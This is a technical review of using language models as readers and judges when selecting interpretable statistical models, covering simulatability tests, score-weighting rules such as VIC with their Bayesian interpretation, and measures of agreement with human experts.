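Singh and colleagues repeated the tests on 41 of the models with other readers. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.83 with those from GPT-5.4 and at 0.85 with those from Claude Haiku 4.5, which also received a slightly reworded prompt. The order of the 41 models was therefore fairly stable, but their scores were not. With GPT-5.4 as the reader, HingeEBM passed 50 per cent of the tests, and TabPFN and the plain EBM fell to almost zero.

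These drops often occurred because GPT-5.4 declined to answer when the text didn't contain the information it needed. GPT-4o sometimes guessed, and some of its guesses were right. A builder should therefore let the reader answer "cannot tell" and measure how many questions it gets right by guessing.

Simple decision trees, in contrast, did better with GPT-5.4. In a related experiment, *VERBA* (2025) had language models describe how other models make decisions. Adding a printout of the described model's internal structure helped more with decision trees than with linear models or neural networks.

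The choice of reader also changes what a search finds. When GPT-5.4 took the tests during the search, the agent mostly produced linear models, compact trees and programs that choose a method for each dataset, rather than the bent lines and curves it had favoured with GPT-4o. The best of these passed 73 per cent of the held-out tests, only four percentage points more than ordinary linear regression.

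Singh and colleagues also checked whether the evolved models help with real analysis. BLADE, a benchmark for data-analysis agents, has 13 datasets, each with a research question and an analysis by human experts. Four agents answered the questions with standard tools, and again with a package of ten evolved models. GPT-4o compared their work with the experts' and marked it out of ten for correctness, completeness and clarity. The weakest agent's average rose from 4.4 to 7.5, and the strongest agent's from 8.1 to 8.7. Scores rose in 51 of the 52 combinations of agent and dataset. Using the same wording to direct the agents to either of two existing packages made little difference, so the emphasis in the prompt can't explain the gains.

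The marking is the weak point, because GPT-4o did it and had also steered most of the search. If GPT-4o favors analyses that quote tidy coefficients, both the search and the marks would be biased toward such analyses. It had the experts' analyses to compare with, which should limit this bias but may not remove it. On mortgage lending data, for example, HingeEBM printed simplified slopes that leave out the hidden correction. These slopes helped agents report a small effect of gender, and the agents' marks rose. Marks from human experts would show whether the analyses had improved.

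### Legible to a machine, legible to a person

Singh and colleagues did not run a study with people, and they write that it is unclear how well their score measures readability for humans. People and language models probably find different tasks difficult. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* notes that the mental effort of tracing a decision path limits which models a person can simulate. A language model might look up a value in a table of four-decimal thresholds more easily than a tired person would. However, many people with a pencil could do the division that the language model got wrong.

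*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gave a prediction test to both kinds of reader, although the model they had to predict was a chatbot. The 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and guessed how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question. In a second phase they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The explanation raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, but their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

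Explanations raised a weaker language model's score by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. These gains aren't directly comparable with the human ones, because the language models worked on a larger set of questions and could apparently decline to guess, which would have lowered their scores before they saw an explanation. On the questions that people had also answered, the language model's guess matched the person's about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. So an explanation that greatly helps a language model may do little for a person except make them more confident.

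A language model can also pass a prediction test without using the explanation it has just read. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, such as whether one would label a biography as a dentist's or a surgeon's. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test items, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 50 per cent. Given only the names of the classes, the language models scored above 70 per cent on several datasets, and explanations of the classifier added little. One method's explanation of the dentist class listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and another's listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", yet the average score on the set of professions that included dentists was 0.712 with both methods.

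Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" created a different problem, because the best-scoring explanation then only revealed the name behind each label, without describing how the classifier works.

Singh and colleagues' tests largely avoid the first problem, because x₀ and x₁ mean nothing outside the printed text. When a candidate has real variable names, a language model may answer from its training data instead. For example, it may answer that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer even if the equation has the opposite sign. A builder can check for this by asking the same questions without showing the candidate, and counting only the improvement over that baseline. Poché and colleagues also recommend using more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong. For an equation, this would mean asking questions where its output differs from what general knowledge would suggest.

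### Language models as study participants

Some researchers have rerun whole human studies with language models as the participants. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeats an experiment about an app that explains its predictions. The explanations either named a cause or described what would have changed the outcome. The app predicted either something familiar (whether a driver was over the alcohol limit) or something unfamiliar (whether a chemical was safe). Participants rated how helpful 16 explanations were, then predicted the app's answers in 16 new cases without explanations and said how confident they were.

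The best two of seven language models reproduced six of the nine statistical findings from the human study. All seven matched the human findings most closely on the prediction task and least closely on confidence, which is a reason to prefer tests with known answers to requests for ratings. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues caution that the original study may have been in the models' training data.

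*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) is a broader comparison, covering 14 more recent language models and five human studies. It tests whether the models rank different kinds of explanation in the same order as people do. The average rank correlation was 0.65. It ranged from 0.51 for people's willingness to follow advice after a loan rejection to 0.76 for their interest in a recommended film. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall score, 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B the lowest, 0.31.

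Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, so a high correlation in one of them could easily occur by chance. Three conditions have six possible orders, and half of those give a correlation of at least 0.5 with the human order. Nearly all the language models had positive correlations in each study, which is more persuasive, but the 14 models' results aren't independent because the models had similar training.

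In the study closest to the task of choosing a readable candidate model, people learned to predict whether a driver was over the alcohol limit and were then tested on new cases. They scored 63.6 per cent after explanations of what would change the result, 61.4 per cent after causal explanations and 59.0 per cent without either. Eight of the 14 language models produced the same order. However, the language models took a different test, in which Kenny and colleagues used artificial data and anonymous variables to stop them from relying on the well-known formula for blood alcohol.

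Kenny and colleagues also work out when a language model's order must match the human one. Let μ(i) be the average human score with explanation i, and ε(i) the amount by which the language model's average differs from it. The order of explanations i and j is safe if

$$|\varepsilon(i) - \varepsilon(j)| < |\mu(i) - \mu(j)|$$

They compare this to two inaccurate thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors are similar enough. An error that affects every candidate equally cancels out. But if a language model finds trees easier than equations, and people don't, the error favours the trees. When two candidates are almost equally readable for people, a small difference in error can reverse their order. In line with this, the rankings were most reliable when the explanations were of very different kinds and had large effects on people.

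Collecting more answers from the same language model won't correct such an error, because it makes the ranking more stable but no closer to the human one. The language models' rankings agreed with their own full-sample rankings on 93 per cent of pairs with 100 answers per condition, and on 97 per cent with 300.

There is other evidence against relying on language models alone. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating their behaviour accurately. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that language models cannot replace people in situations too far from their training data. Working with a newly discovered equation could easily be such a situation.

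Only one of Kenny and colleagues' five studies had specialists as human participants. In that study, 70 healthcare professionals each used one of three dashboards to edit a model's training data. The language models' average correlation with the human result was 0.57, but the uncertainty interval for three of them ran from −1 to 1, and two recent Claude models had correlations of −0.5. Kenny and colleagues note that the dashboards overlapped and the differences between the human groups were small, which makes any ranking fragile. They suggest using language models to compare the options and then, optionally, piloting a shortlist with people. If the options are meant for specialists, the pilot participants should be specialists too.

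## Combining the judge's score with fit and complexity

Once a judge has scored the candidates, the builder needs a rule for weighing those scores against fit and complexity. The microscopy system chose the law with the highest plausibility score and ignored fit at that step. Most builders will want to keep considering fit, and the several ways of doing so can select different candidates from the same scores.

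### The same scores, different winners

Suppose a search returns four candidates. BIC here is the textbook version, where lower is better, and the judge scores out of 150.

| Candidate | BIC | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 60 |
| B | 206 | 90 |
| C | 240 | 120 |
| D | 225 | 100 |

BIC alone picks A. A threshold rule considers only the candidates whose BIC is within a set limit of the best, say 10 units, and picks the one the judge scored highest, which is B. Symbolic regression programs already use such rules to trade fit against simplicity. *Shared Symbolic Backbones for Physically Consistent Multi-Output Symbolic Regression* (2026) finally chooses the simplest model whose error is within a small tolerance of the best. A builder can also reverse the order by setting a minimum score and then picking the best fit. A minimum of 80 gives B again, but a minimum of 110 gives C, however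 badly it fits, because this order, unlike the first, doesn't limit how much fit the builder gives up for a higher score.

A weighted sum multiplies the score by a weight α and subtracts BIC. A has the highest sum if α is below 0.2, B if α is between 0.2 and about 1.13, and C above that. The outcome therefore depends on α, and the table gives no basis for choosing α.

With a Pareto front, nobody has to choose a weight. The front keeps every candidate that no other candidate matches or beats on all criteria at once. All four candidates are on the front here. A fifth with a BIC of 210 and a score of 80 would not be, because B beats it on both. In *MATHMO*, Liu and van der Schaar use language models to bring subjective preferences into a search that returns such a front. Somebody still has to choose from the front, and fronts tend to grow as criteria are added. But a front also keeps candidates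 that a weighted sum would never select. No value of α selects D, although a specialist might well prefer it to both B and C.

The judge can also act before there are any finished candidates to score. In *InsightSR* (2026), a language model recommends some mathematical operators and marks others as physically implausible. A modified version of PySR then computes the complexity of a formula f as

$$C'(f) = \sum_{o \in f} (c_o + \omega_o)$$

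where $c_o$ is the ordinary cost of operator o and $\omega_o$ is the language model's adjustment, negative for a recommended operator and positive for an implausible one. Formulas made of favoured parts look simpler than they are, and so survive more easily on the front of accuracy and complexity. This is cheap, since the language model doesn't have to read every formula. However, it scores the parts and never the whole. A cosine may be absurd in one term and exactly right in another, and the adjustment is the same for both.

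Finally, a builder can put the criterion in the instructions for the language model that proposes candidates, as Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) did in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*. Their rule for keeping candidates has no term for the criterion.

### A judge that reads plots

The weighted sum is the easiest of these rules to analyse. *Automated Model Discovery via Multi-modal & Multi-step Pipeline* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2025) gives a full example. Its candidates are Gaussian process kernels, which the Automatic Statistician also searches over.

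A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, and its kernel determines which curves are likely. A linear kernel favours straight lines, a periodic kernel favours repeating patterns, and a squared-exponential kernel favours smooth curves without a fixed shape. Adding two kernels adds their patterns. Multiplying a periodic kernel by a linear one gives a pattern whose swings grow over time, like the seasonal swings in airline passenger numbers. After fitting, the process predicts a mean curve with an uncertainty band. The curve and band extend past the last data point, where two kernels that fitted equally well can give very different predictions.

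In each of five rounds, one vision-language model analyses the data by writing and running code, then proposes new kernels. A program fits them. A second vision-language model, the judge, looks at plots of the predictions and gives three scores from 0 to 50:

- **Resemblance.** Does the mean curve look like the data?
- **Uncertainty.** How narrow is the band, and does it widen at the edges?
- **Behaviour beyond the data.** On a plot extended by 20 per cent at each end, does the curve keep its pattern, or does it suddenly flatten out?

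The judge gives each score twice, and the program averages the two and adds up the three parts. Lee and colleagues call the resulting rule the Visual Information Criterion:

$$\mathrm{VIC} = \alpha \cdot \text{score} - \mathrm{BIC}$$

The highest value wins. (In practice the program also favours recent candidates when it picks models to build on, so VIC is not quite the whole rule.)

The three questions don't test interpretability, since the judge sees curves and never has to read the kernel. The third comes closest to testing domain plausibility, because someone who knows air travel would reject a forecast in which traffic suddenly stops growing. But the prompt fixes in advance what counts as a good curve. A straight mean line that follows the trend gets 10 to 20 points for resemblance, and a moderate band gets at most 30 for uncertainty. Some data really are straight lines with a lot of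 noise, and the rubric gives a correct forecast of such data a low score.

### What the weight means

The weight has an exact meaning in terms of probability. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a candidate M given the data D satisfies

$$\log p(M \mid D) = \log p(D \mid M) + \log p(M) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the log evidence, which −BIC/2 approximates. The second is the prior, meaning how probable the candidate was before anyone saw the data. Ranking by BIC alone amounts to giving every candidate the same prior, an assumption that *Score-Based Methods for Selecting Direct Causes in Reweighted Distributions* (2026) makes explicit. Halving VIC, which doesn't change the ranking, gives

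$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{VIC} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{BIC} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha \cdot \text{score}$$

so the judge's term stands exactly where the log prior stood. Using VIC is therefore the same as using the prior

$$p(M) \propto \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha \cdot \text{score}\right)$$

With α = 1, a candidate that scores ten points more than its rival has prior odds of e⁵, or about 148 to 1, in its favour. This is already a strong prior for a difference of ten points out of 150. The data would have to favour the rival by more than 148 to 1 for it to become the more probable of the two.

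For the kernel experiments, Lee and colleagues set α to 50 to balance the judge's score with BIC. At that setting, a ten-point difference in score multiplies the prior odds by e²⁵⁰, a number with 109 digits, and a one-point difference multiplies them by 72 billion. With 100 observations, one point offsets the BIC penalty for about 11 extra parameters. Even half a point, the smallest difference that averaging two whole-number scores can produce, multiplies the odds by about 270,000, so a small variation in how the judge reads a plot could decide between two good candidates.

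Lee and colleagues describe no rescaling of the scores. If their program first divided each score by 50, then α = 50 would be the same as α = 1 on the original scale, and the odds for ten points would be 148 to 1. Anyone who reuses the rule should check this first, because rescaling would greatly reduce the weight of the judge's score.

The paper's derivation starts from a milder prior, proportional to the judge's score for structure raised to the power α. Under that prior, going from 40 to 50 points with α = 50 would multiply the odds by 1.25⁵⁰, or about 70,000. The last step then replaces twice the logarithm of the scores with the judge's marks themselves. But the judge is prompted for ordinary marks, and nothing in the prompt would lead a language model to give them on a logarithmic scale.

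Calling this a prior is also a problem, because a prior should describe beliefs held before seeing the data. The judge's input includes predictions already fitted to the data and, for the resemblance question, the data itself. Lee and colleagues partly address this by treating the fitness scores as a change to the likelihood. But they also report that visual fitness correlates highly with the likelihood already in BIC, so part of the judge's score probably counts the same fit a second time. A score based only on the kernel and a description of the subject would be much closer to a real prior.

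### Picking a weight on purpose

The same algebra can be run backwards. If R is the range of the score, and K is the strongest evidence that the builder would ever let the judge overturn, expressed as odds, then

$$\alpha = \frac{2 \ln K}{R}$$

For a range of 150 and odds of 100 to 1, α is about 0.06. A ten-point difference in the judge's score then multiplies the odds by 1.36, and with 100 observations the score's entire range counts as much as two parameters. This seems a far more sensible starting value than 50, at least until someone shows that the judge's score deserves more weight.

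A builder with access to specialists can estimate the weight instead. Show them pairs of candidates that fit equally well and whose scores differ by ten points. If they prefer the higher-scoring one twice as often as the other, ten points are worth odds of 2 to 1, and α is 2 ln 2 / 10, or about 0.14. (This treats the specialists' preferences as if they were probabilities of being right, which is generous to the specialists.)

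The weight should stay fixed as the dataset grows. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) notes that BIC selects the true model with a probability approaching one as data accumulate, provided that the true model is among the candidates. A prior of fixed strength only delays this, but the delay can be long. Suppose the judge gives a ten-point lead to a candidate whose only fault is one useless parameter. With α = 1, BIC's penalty on that parameter overcomes the lead after about 22,000 observations. With α = 50, it would take about 10²¹⁷ observations, more than any dataset could contain. If a builder raises α for each larger dataset to keep the two terms in balance, the judge's influence never fades, and its score no longer acts like a prior.

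The value of α is also meaningful only within the scoring rule it was chosen for. When Lee and colleagues applied their method to symbolic regression, they replaced BIC with a normalised squared error plus a complexity penalty, and set α to 0.05, a thousandth of its earlier value. This doesn't show that they trusted the judge less, because the other term was on a different scale. The weight also no longer converts into odds, because the sum no longer includes the log evidence.

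### Whether the judge helped

On seven real time series, the full system had an average test error of 0.107 (root mean square), compared with 0.302 for the Automatic Statistician. That comparison changes the proposer as well as the judge. Lee and colleagues separated the two on four of the series, replacing the judge with plain BIC and the multi-step proposer with a single-step one similar to Li and colleagues'. The mean squared errors were:

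| Proposer | Selection rule | Airline | Solar | Mauna Loa | Wheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | BIC | 0.0810 | 0.1791 | 0.2820 | 0.0216 |
| Single-step | VIC | 0.0698 | 0.0820 | 0.2863 | 0.0498 |
| Multi-step | BIC | 0.0029 | 0.0822 | 0.0198 | 0.0135 |
| Multi-step | VIC | 0.0028 | 0.0819 | 0.0032 | 0.0216 |

With the multi-step proposer, adding the judge cut the error on the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record to about a sixth, raised it by 60 per cent on wheat, and barely changed it on solar irradiance and airline passengers. With the single-step proposer, the judge reduced the error a lot on solar irradiance and somewhat on airline passengers, made no real difference on Mauna Loa, and more than doubled the error on wheat. The better proposer accounts for most of the improvement on airline passengers and Mauna Loa. The results don't show how much each figure would vary if someone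 ran the search again, so the consistent harm on wheat and the large gain on Mauna Loa could both be partly luck.

The examples that Lee and colleagues plot make the mechanism believable. On the airline series, the kernel that scored better on BIC had a forecast that dropped just past the end of the data, while the one that scored better on VIC had a forecast that kept rising. The examples also show test error climbing from round to round under BIC alone and staying low under VIC. It isn't clear whether this took a vision-language model, since a program could hold back the last stretch of the data and measure the forecast directly. The judge has a clearer advantage when there are too few data to hold any back.

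A larger language model didn't guarantee a better result. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o-mini as both proposer and judge, the average test error rose from 0.107 to 0.156, almost entirely because of one series of call-centre records.

Lee and colleagues also compared the judge with people, who rated models from 1 to 5 on fitness, uncertainty and behaviour at the edges. They call the correlation high and plot it, but give no coefficient in the text. They do not say how many people took part, or whether any of them knew about statistics or the subjects of the data. The raters also had nearly the same rubric as the judge, in which, for instance, an almost invisible band scored 5 for uncertainty and a flat line scored 1 for fitness. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the judge can read a plot as instructed, but it is little evidence that a climate scientist would choose the same kernel.

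### Putting the criterion in the instructions

Li and colleagues' system, BoxLM, writes and criticizes statistical models in rounds. In each round, a language model (GPT-4 with vision) receives the data, a description of what they measure, and the best programs so far, and writes several new statistical models as short programs. Standard software fits these models and scores their predictive fit. In a second call, a language model reads the leading programs, their scores and summaries of their predictions, and writes criticism in ordinary English. The next round's prompt includes this criticism, with the best-fitting programs as examples.

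The language model's judgment of plausibility therefore enters through the programs it proposes, and it can conflict with fit. One dataset counted peregrine falcons in the French Jura over four decades. When the language model had this information, it wrote a logistic growth model, a standard model in ecology that describes a population rising and then leveling off. But the falcon population had fallen at first, which a logistic growth curve can't reproduce. On the real data, the program scored −173.1 for predictive fit, well below the −142.2 of a model written by a human expert.

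Li and colleagues then ran the task on simulated data, with and without the labels that revealed the subject. The program written with the labels scored −179.1, and the one written without them scored −136.4. Without the labels, the language model used a quartic polynomial, which has no ecological meaning but is flexible enough to follow the data.

If we treat the gap of about 43 as a difference in log evidence, which is only roughly right because these scores come from cross-validation, we can work out how a weighted sum would have ranked the two programs. With α = 1, a judge would have to score the first program 85 points higher to offset the gap, compared with two points higher with α = 50.

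The experiment most relevant to interpretability started from the Lotka–Volterra equations, a classic model of predators and prey. Li and colleagues simulated data from a slightly altered version and gave the language model a program that corrected the equations with a neural network. In one condition, they asked for a model that would be interpretable to an ecology expert, who had suggested a "Holling's type II response". This is a known refinement in which each predator's catch levels off when prey are plentiful, because handling each animal takes time. In another condition, they left out that request.

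With the request, one of the resulting programs set each predator's catch to

$$\frac{a\,b}{1 + h(b)\,b}$$

where b is the number of prey, a is a constant, and h(b) is a handling time that a small neural network computes from b. Without the request, the program kept the classic equations and added the network's outputs to them, multiplied by 0.02 for the prey and 0.06 for the predators.

Li and colleagues measured prediction error on test data, averaged over three runs, and both versions beat the standard equations and two neural-network baselines. So asking for interpretability did not stop the system from finding a model that predicted well. To assess interpretability, they printed a representative program from each condition and explained why the first makes more ecological sense. No ecologist rated the programs, and nobody tested whether a reader could predict their outputs. The first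 program does look more interpretable, since an ecologist would recognise the fraction and know what h stands for. But h(b) is still a neural network, so nobody could work out its value from the printed code. The request also specified the refinement, so the result shows that a language model can follow an expert's suggestion, but not that it knows what experts find interpretable.

An instruction like this works as a prior whose strength nobody has set. It makes some candidates more likely to appear and others less likely, and a candidate that never appears has no score to check. Selecting programs by fit can also undo the instruction's effect by keeping an opaque program that predicted slightly better. A builder could still use the instruction to get better candidates, then score them separately with a known weight. Researchers could test the instruction itself by shuffling together the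 programs from Li and colleagues' two conditions, removing the language model's comments from the code, and asking ecologists which programs they would be willing to use.

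## Measuring agreement with experts

Every language model that judges candidate models should be checked against experts. Asking ecologists which programs they would use is a small version of such a check. A full version requires several specialists, about 100 candidates and some statistics, and should be done before anyone sets the weight on the judge's score.

### Setting up the comparison

The experts should match the people who will use the chosen model, so nurses should rate a risk formula meant for nurses, even if statisticians are easier to recruit. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends at least three raters and 50 to 100 items, which is feasible for most projects.

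One rater isn't enough because a single person's ratings are noisy. If r is the reliability of one rater (roughly, the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from the items themselves), the average of k raters has reliability

$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), trained people rated how well a sentence captured the nuance of an interview excerpt. One rater had a reliability of 0.49, and the average of three had a reliability of 0.74. Five would have reached about 0.83. Each extra rater adds less, so after four or five the money is probably better spent on more candidates.

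A random sample of the equations the search returns shows how well the judge performs on ordinary output. But much of that output may be easy to judge, and a judge can look good just by telling sensible equations from absurd ones. The builder therefore also needs a sample of close calls between equations that fit the data about equally well. The builder should analyse the two samples separately, because hard cases tend to lower agreement.

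The experts should see the candidates in random order, with the same text, variable names and units as the judge. They should not see the judge's score, the fit statistics, one another's ratings or the name of the system that produced each candidate. If they only apply the judge's rubric, as the people who rated Lee and colleagues' plots nearly did, close agreement may just show that the experts and the judge followed the same instructions. Asking a plain question such as "Would you use this model in your own work?" before the experts see the rubric helps avoid this.

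Showing each expert a few candidates twice, some days apart, reveals how often they repeat their own judgments. An early study suggests that this is worthwhile. In *Subjectivity in Unsupervised Machine Learning Model Selection*, Chen and Cummings (2023) asked 33 people with some machine learning experience to choose among hidden Markov models with 2 to 20 states. These models explain a sequence of observations using a small number of hidden states. For each of three datasets, participants saw which models scored best on seven information criteria and three cross-validation measures.

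When two of the cross-validation measures favoured the same model, 31 of the 33 people chose it, but when all three disagreed, people's choices were spread across the models. Thirteen people (39 per cent) changed their ranking of the kinds of evidence so often between datasets that Chen and Cummings classed them as inconsistent. Some of these changes may have been sensible, since the datasets differed in size, but only two of the 13 gave that reason.

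ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Google Bard each answered the same questions three times, and each gave different answers to an identical prompt at least once. Newer models may be more consistent, but a builder should still run the judge more than once on each candidate.

### Correlation and the size of the scores

Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the experts'. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their order. Both equal 1 if the judge gives every candidate exactly one point more than the experts do. That offset does no harm in a ranking or a weighted sum, but it would let weak candidates past a minimum score. If the judge instead spreads its scores more widely or narrowly than the experts do, it also distorts a weighted sum, because differences between scores count for too much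 or too little.

Han and colleagues found both a moderate correlation and a large offset. Five language models wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged them all. Four people rated 60 of the interpretations, with three people assigned to each. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages were:

| Model | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
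| GPT-5.1 | 4.05 | 4.82 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.94 | 4.94 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.78 | 4.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.58 | 4.14 |
| Command R+ | 3.48 | 4.54 |

The rank correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ratings is 0.60, but with only five models that could easily be chance (p = 0.28). The judge's averages were 0.91 points higher than the human averages, a larger gap than the 0.57 points between the best and worst models in the human ratings. Some of the difference may arise because people rated accuracy, nuance and coherence, whereas the judge rated faithfulness, correctness and coherence.

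Han and colleagues suggest using such a judge to eliminate weak models and having people judge the rest. The judge and the people ranked the same two of the five models lowest. However, a random guess would pick those two one time in ten, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped mid-sentence, which is easy to spot. The judge also ranked the people's favourite model third.

On single excerpts, the disagreements could be much larger. When a speaker said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this interpretation 4.89, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker hadn't explicitly said so. Another speaker said little more than "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", which a model described as extensive teaching experience. People gave that 2.22 and the judge gave it 5. A model judging equations might likewise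 reward a candidate equation for using a field's vocabulary and miss what a specialist would infer from the equation's form.

The judge's coherence score had the highest correlation with the overall human rating, at 0.67. But 59 of the 60 excerpts received the top mark for coherence, and four of the five models had averages within 0.006 points of each other. This is why it helps to check the spread of the scores before trusting a correlation.

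### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Many judges give a verdict instead of a score, and the simplest measure is then raw agreement, the share of candidates on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict. Suppose that a panel of experts accepts 80 of 100 candidates by majority vote and a judge accepts 85:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 72 | 8 | 80 |
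| Experts reject | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 72 + 7 = 79 candidates, so raw agreement is 79 per cent. A judge that accepted every candidate would reach 80 per cent.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It first works out how often the two sides would agree by luck if they kept their acceptance rates but handed out their verdicts at random. Both would accept 0.80 × 0.85 = 68 per cent of the candidates and both would reject 0.20 × 0.15 = 3 per cent, which makes 71 per cent in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond luck, as a share of the most there could be:

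$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.79 - 0.71}{1 - 0.71} \approx 0.28$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by luck. A perfect judge has a kappa of 1, and the judge that accepts everything has a kappa of 0.

The second row of the table matters most to a builder who wants to filter out bad candidates. The judge rejects only 7 of the 20 candidates that the experts reject. It also rejects 8 that the experts accept, so most of its rejections are mistakes. Filtering with the judge reduces the share of bad candidates only from 20 per cent to 15 per cent.

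Kappa also depends on the mix of candidates. The table below keeps the judge's error rates the same (it accepts 90 per cent of good candidates and catches 35 per cent of bad ones) and changes only how many good candidates there are:

| Candidates that experts accept | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 79% | 0.28 |
| 95% | 87% | 0.16 |

Raw agreement rises from row to row though the judge hasn't improved, and kappa drops sharply when bad candidates become rare. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between samples with different shares of bad candidates, and it helps to report the two error rates as well. Those rates are unreliable if the sample has too few bad candidates. If the judge catches 7 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 57 per cent. Adding candidates that the experts are likely to reject would narrow that range.

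Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha (which has nothing to do with the weight α in a selection rule) handles any number of raters, copes with missing ratings and can also treat a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. It is defined as

$$\text{alpha} = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same candidate, and $D_e$ the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings among the candidates. In the example, alpha is also 0.28. Because it can cover a whole panel, alpha is the more convenient way to measure how far the experts agree among themselves.

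Agreement between experts has to be measured first, because it determines whether a judge's kappa with them is good or bad. A judge that agrees with experts at 0.28 is about as useful as another expert if the experts agree with each other at 0.30, but far less useful if they agree at 0.80.

### Could the judge replace one of the experts?

Calderon and colleagues turn this comparison into a yes-or-no test, the alternative annotator test. It asks whether the judge matches a group of experts about as well as one of their own members does:

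1. Leave out one expert. For each candidate, work out how closely the judge matches the remaining experts, and how closely the expert left out matches them. For verdicts, closeness is the share of the remaining experts who gave the same verdict. For scores, it depends on the root-mean-square distance from theirs.
2. Find the share of candidates on which the judge was at least as close as the expert, $\rho^f$, and the share on which the expert was at least as close as the judge, $\rho^h$. Ties count for both.
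3. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance ε reflects the fact that a judge costs less than a person. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests (the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which allows for tests that depend on one another).
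5. Find the winning rate ω, the share of experts whom the judge beats. The judge passes if ω is at least 0.5.

The result can depend on ε. Suppose that the judge and an expert tie on 72 of 100 candidates, the expert is closer on 18 and the judge is closer on 10. Then $\rho^h$ is 0.90 and $\rho^f$ is 0.82. The judge wins with ε = 0.2 (p ≈ 0.01) even though the expert did better, but it doesn't win with ε = 0.1. A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough for its price. The allowance is largest for experts because their time costs the most.

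*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to descriptions of learned features. A feature here is a direction or unit inside a language model, and its description is a written account of what the feature represents, such as "gaming". The judge, GPT-4o mini, read a description and three sets of texts. The model containing the features had written one set while the researchers amplified the described feature, and the other two while they amplified random features. The judge had to pick the set that matched the description.

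Three graduate students did the same for 100 features. With ε = 0.15, the winning rate was 1 (p = 0.03), meaning the judge won against all three students. This supports using a judge to match texts to descriptions, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't ask it how interpretable the features were. Unlike a plausibility rating, the task also had a known answer, so the judge could be checked without human raters.

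When a list contains few bad candidates, a judge can pass the test without catching any of them. For example, three experts might agree on everything, accepting 90 candidates and rejecting 10, while the judge accepts all 100. The judge ties with each expert on 90 candidates and loses on 10, which gives $\rho^f$ = 0.90 and $\rho^h$ = 1. This gap is well within the allowance of 0.2, so the judge passes with a winning rate of 1. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for such unbalanced data, and anyone screening candidate models will probably need it.

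*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, which also works when different experts rated different candidates. It draws a random sample of candidates and three human ratings for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human set and for the mixed set, and repeats the whole process a few hundred times. The judge passes if the mixed set's disagreement (1 minus alpha) is less than 10 per cent above the human set's in at least about 95 per cent of the samples.

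The judge that accepts everything would fail this test. Replacing one of the three experts with it would cut alpha from 1 to about 0.47, and the allowance is zero because the experts never disagree. Other methods use a few expert labels to correct totals calculated from a judge's verdicts, but they don't show whether the judge can replace an expert.

### How judges have done

Language-model judges have passed the test on some questions and failed it on others, even within the same dataset. Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six language models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Accuracy alone did not predict the outcome well. GPT-4o passed on a word-association task where it matched the crowd workers' majority only 38 per cent of the time, but failed on a comparison of chatbot conversations where it matched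 the experts' majority 68 per cent of the time.

Three of the datasets had ratings from experts. In one, experts assessed the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers. Every model passed on sensitivity, but all failed on four of the ten aspects, often ones that needed emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. In another, experts rated summaries, and most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. Skilled raters, not classed as experts, scored images of skin lesions, where the models could judge colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

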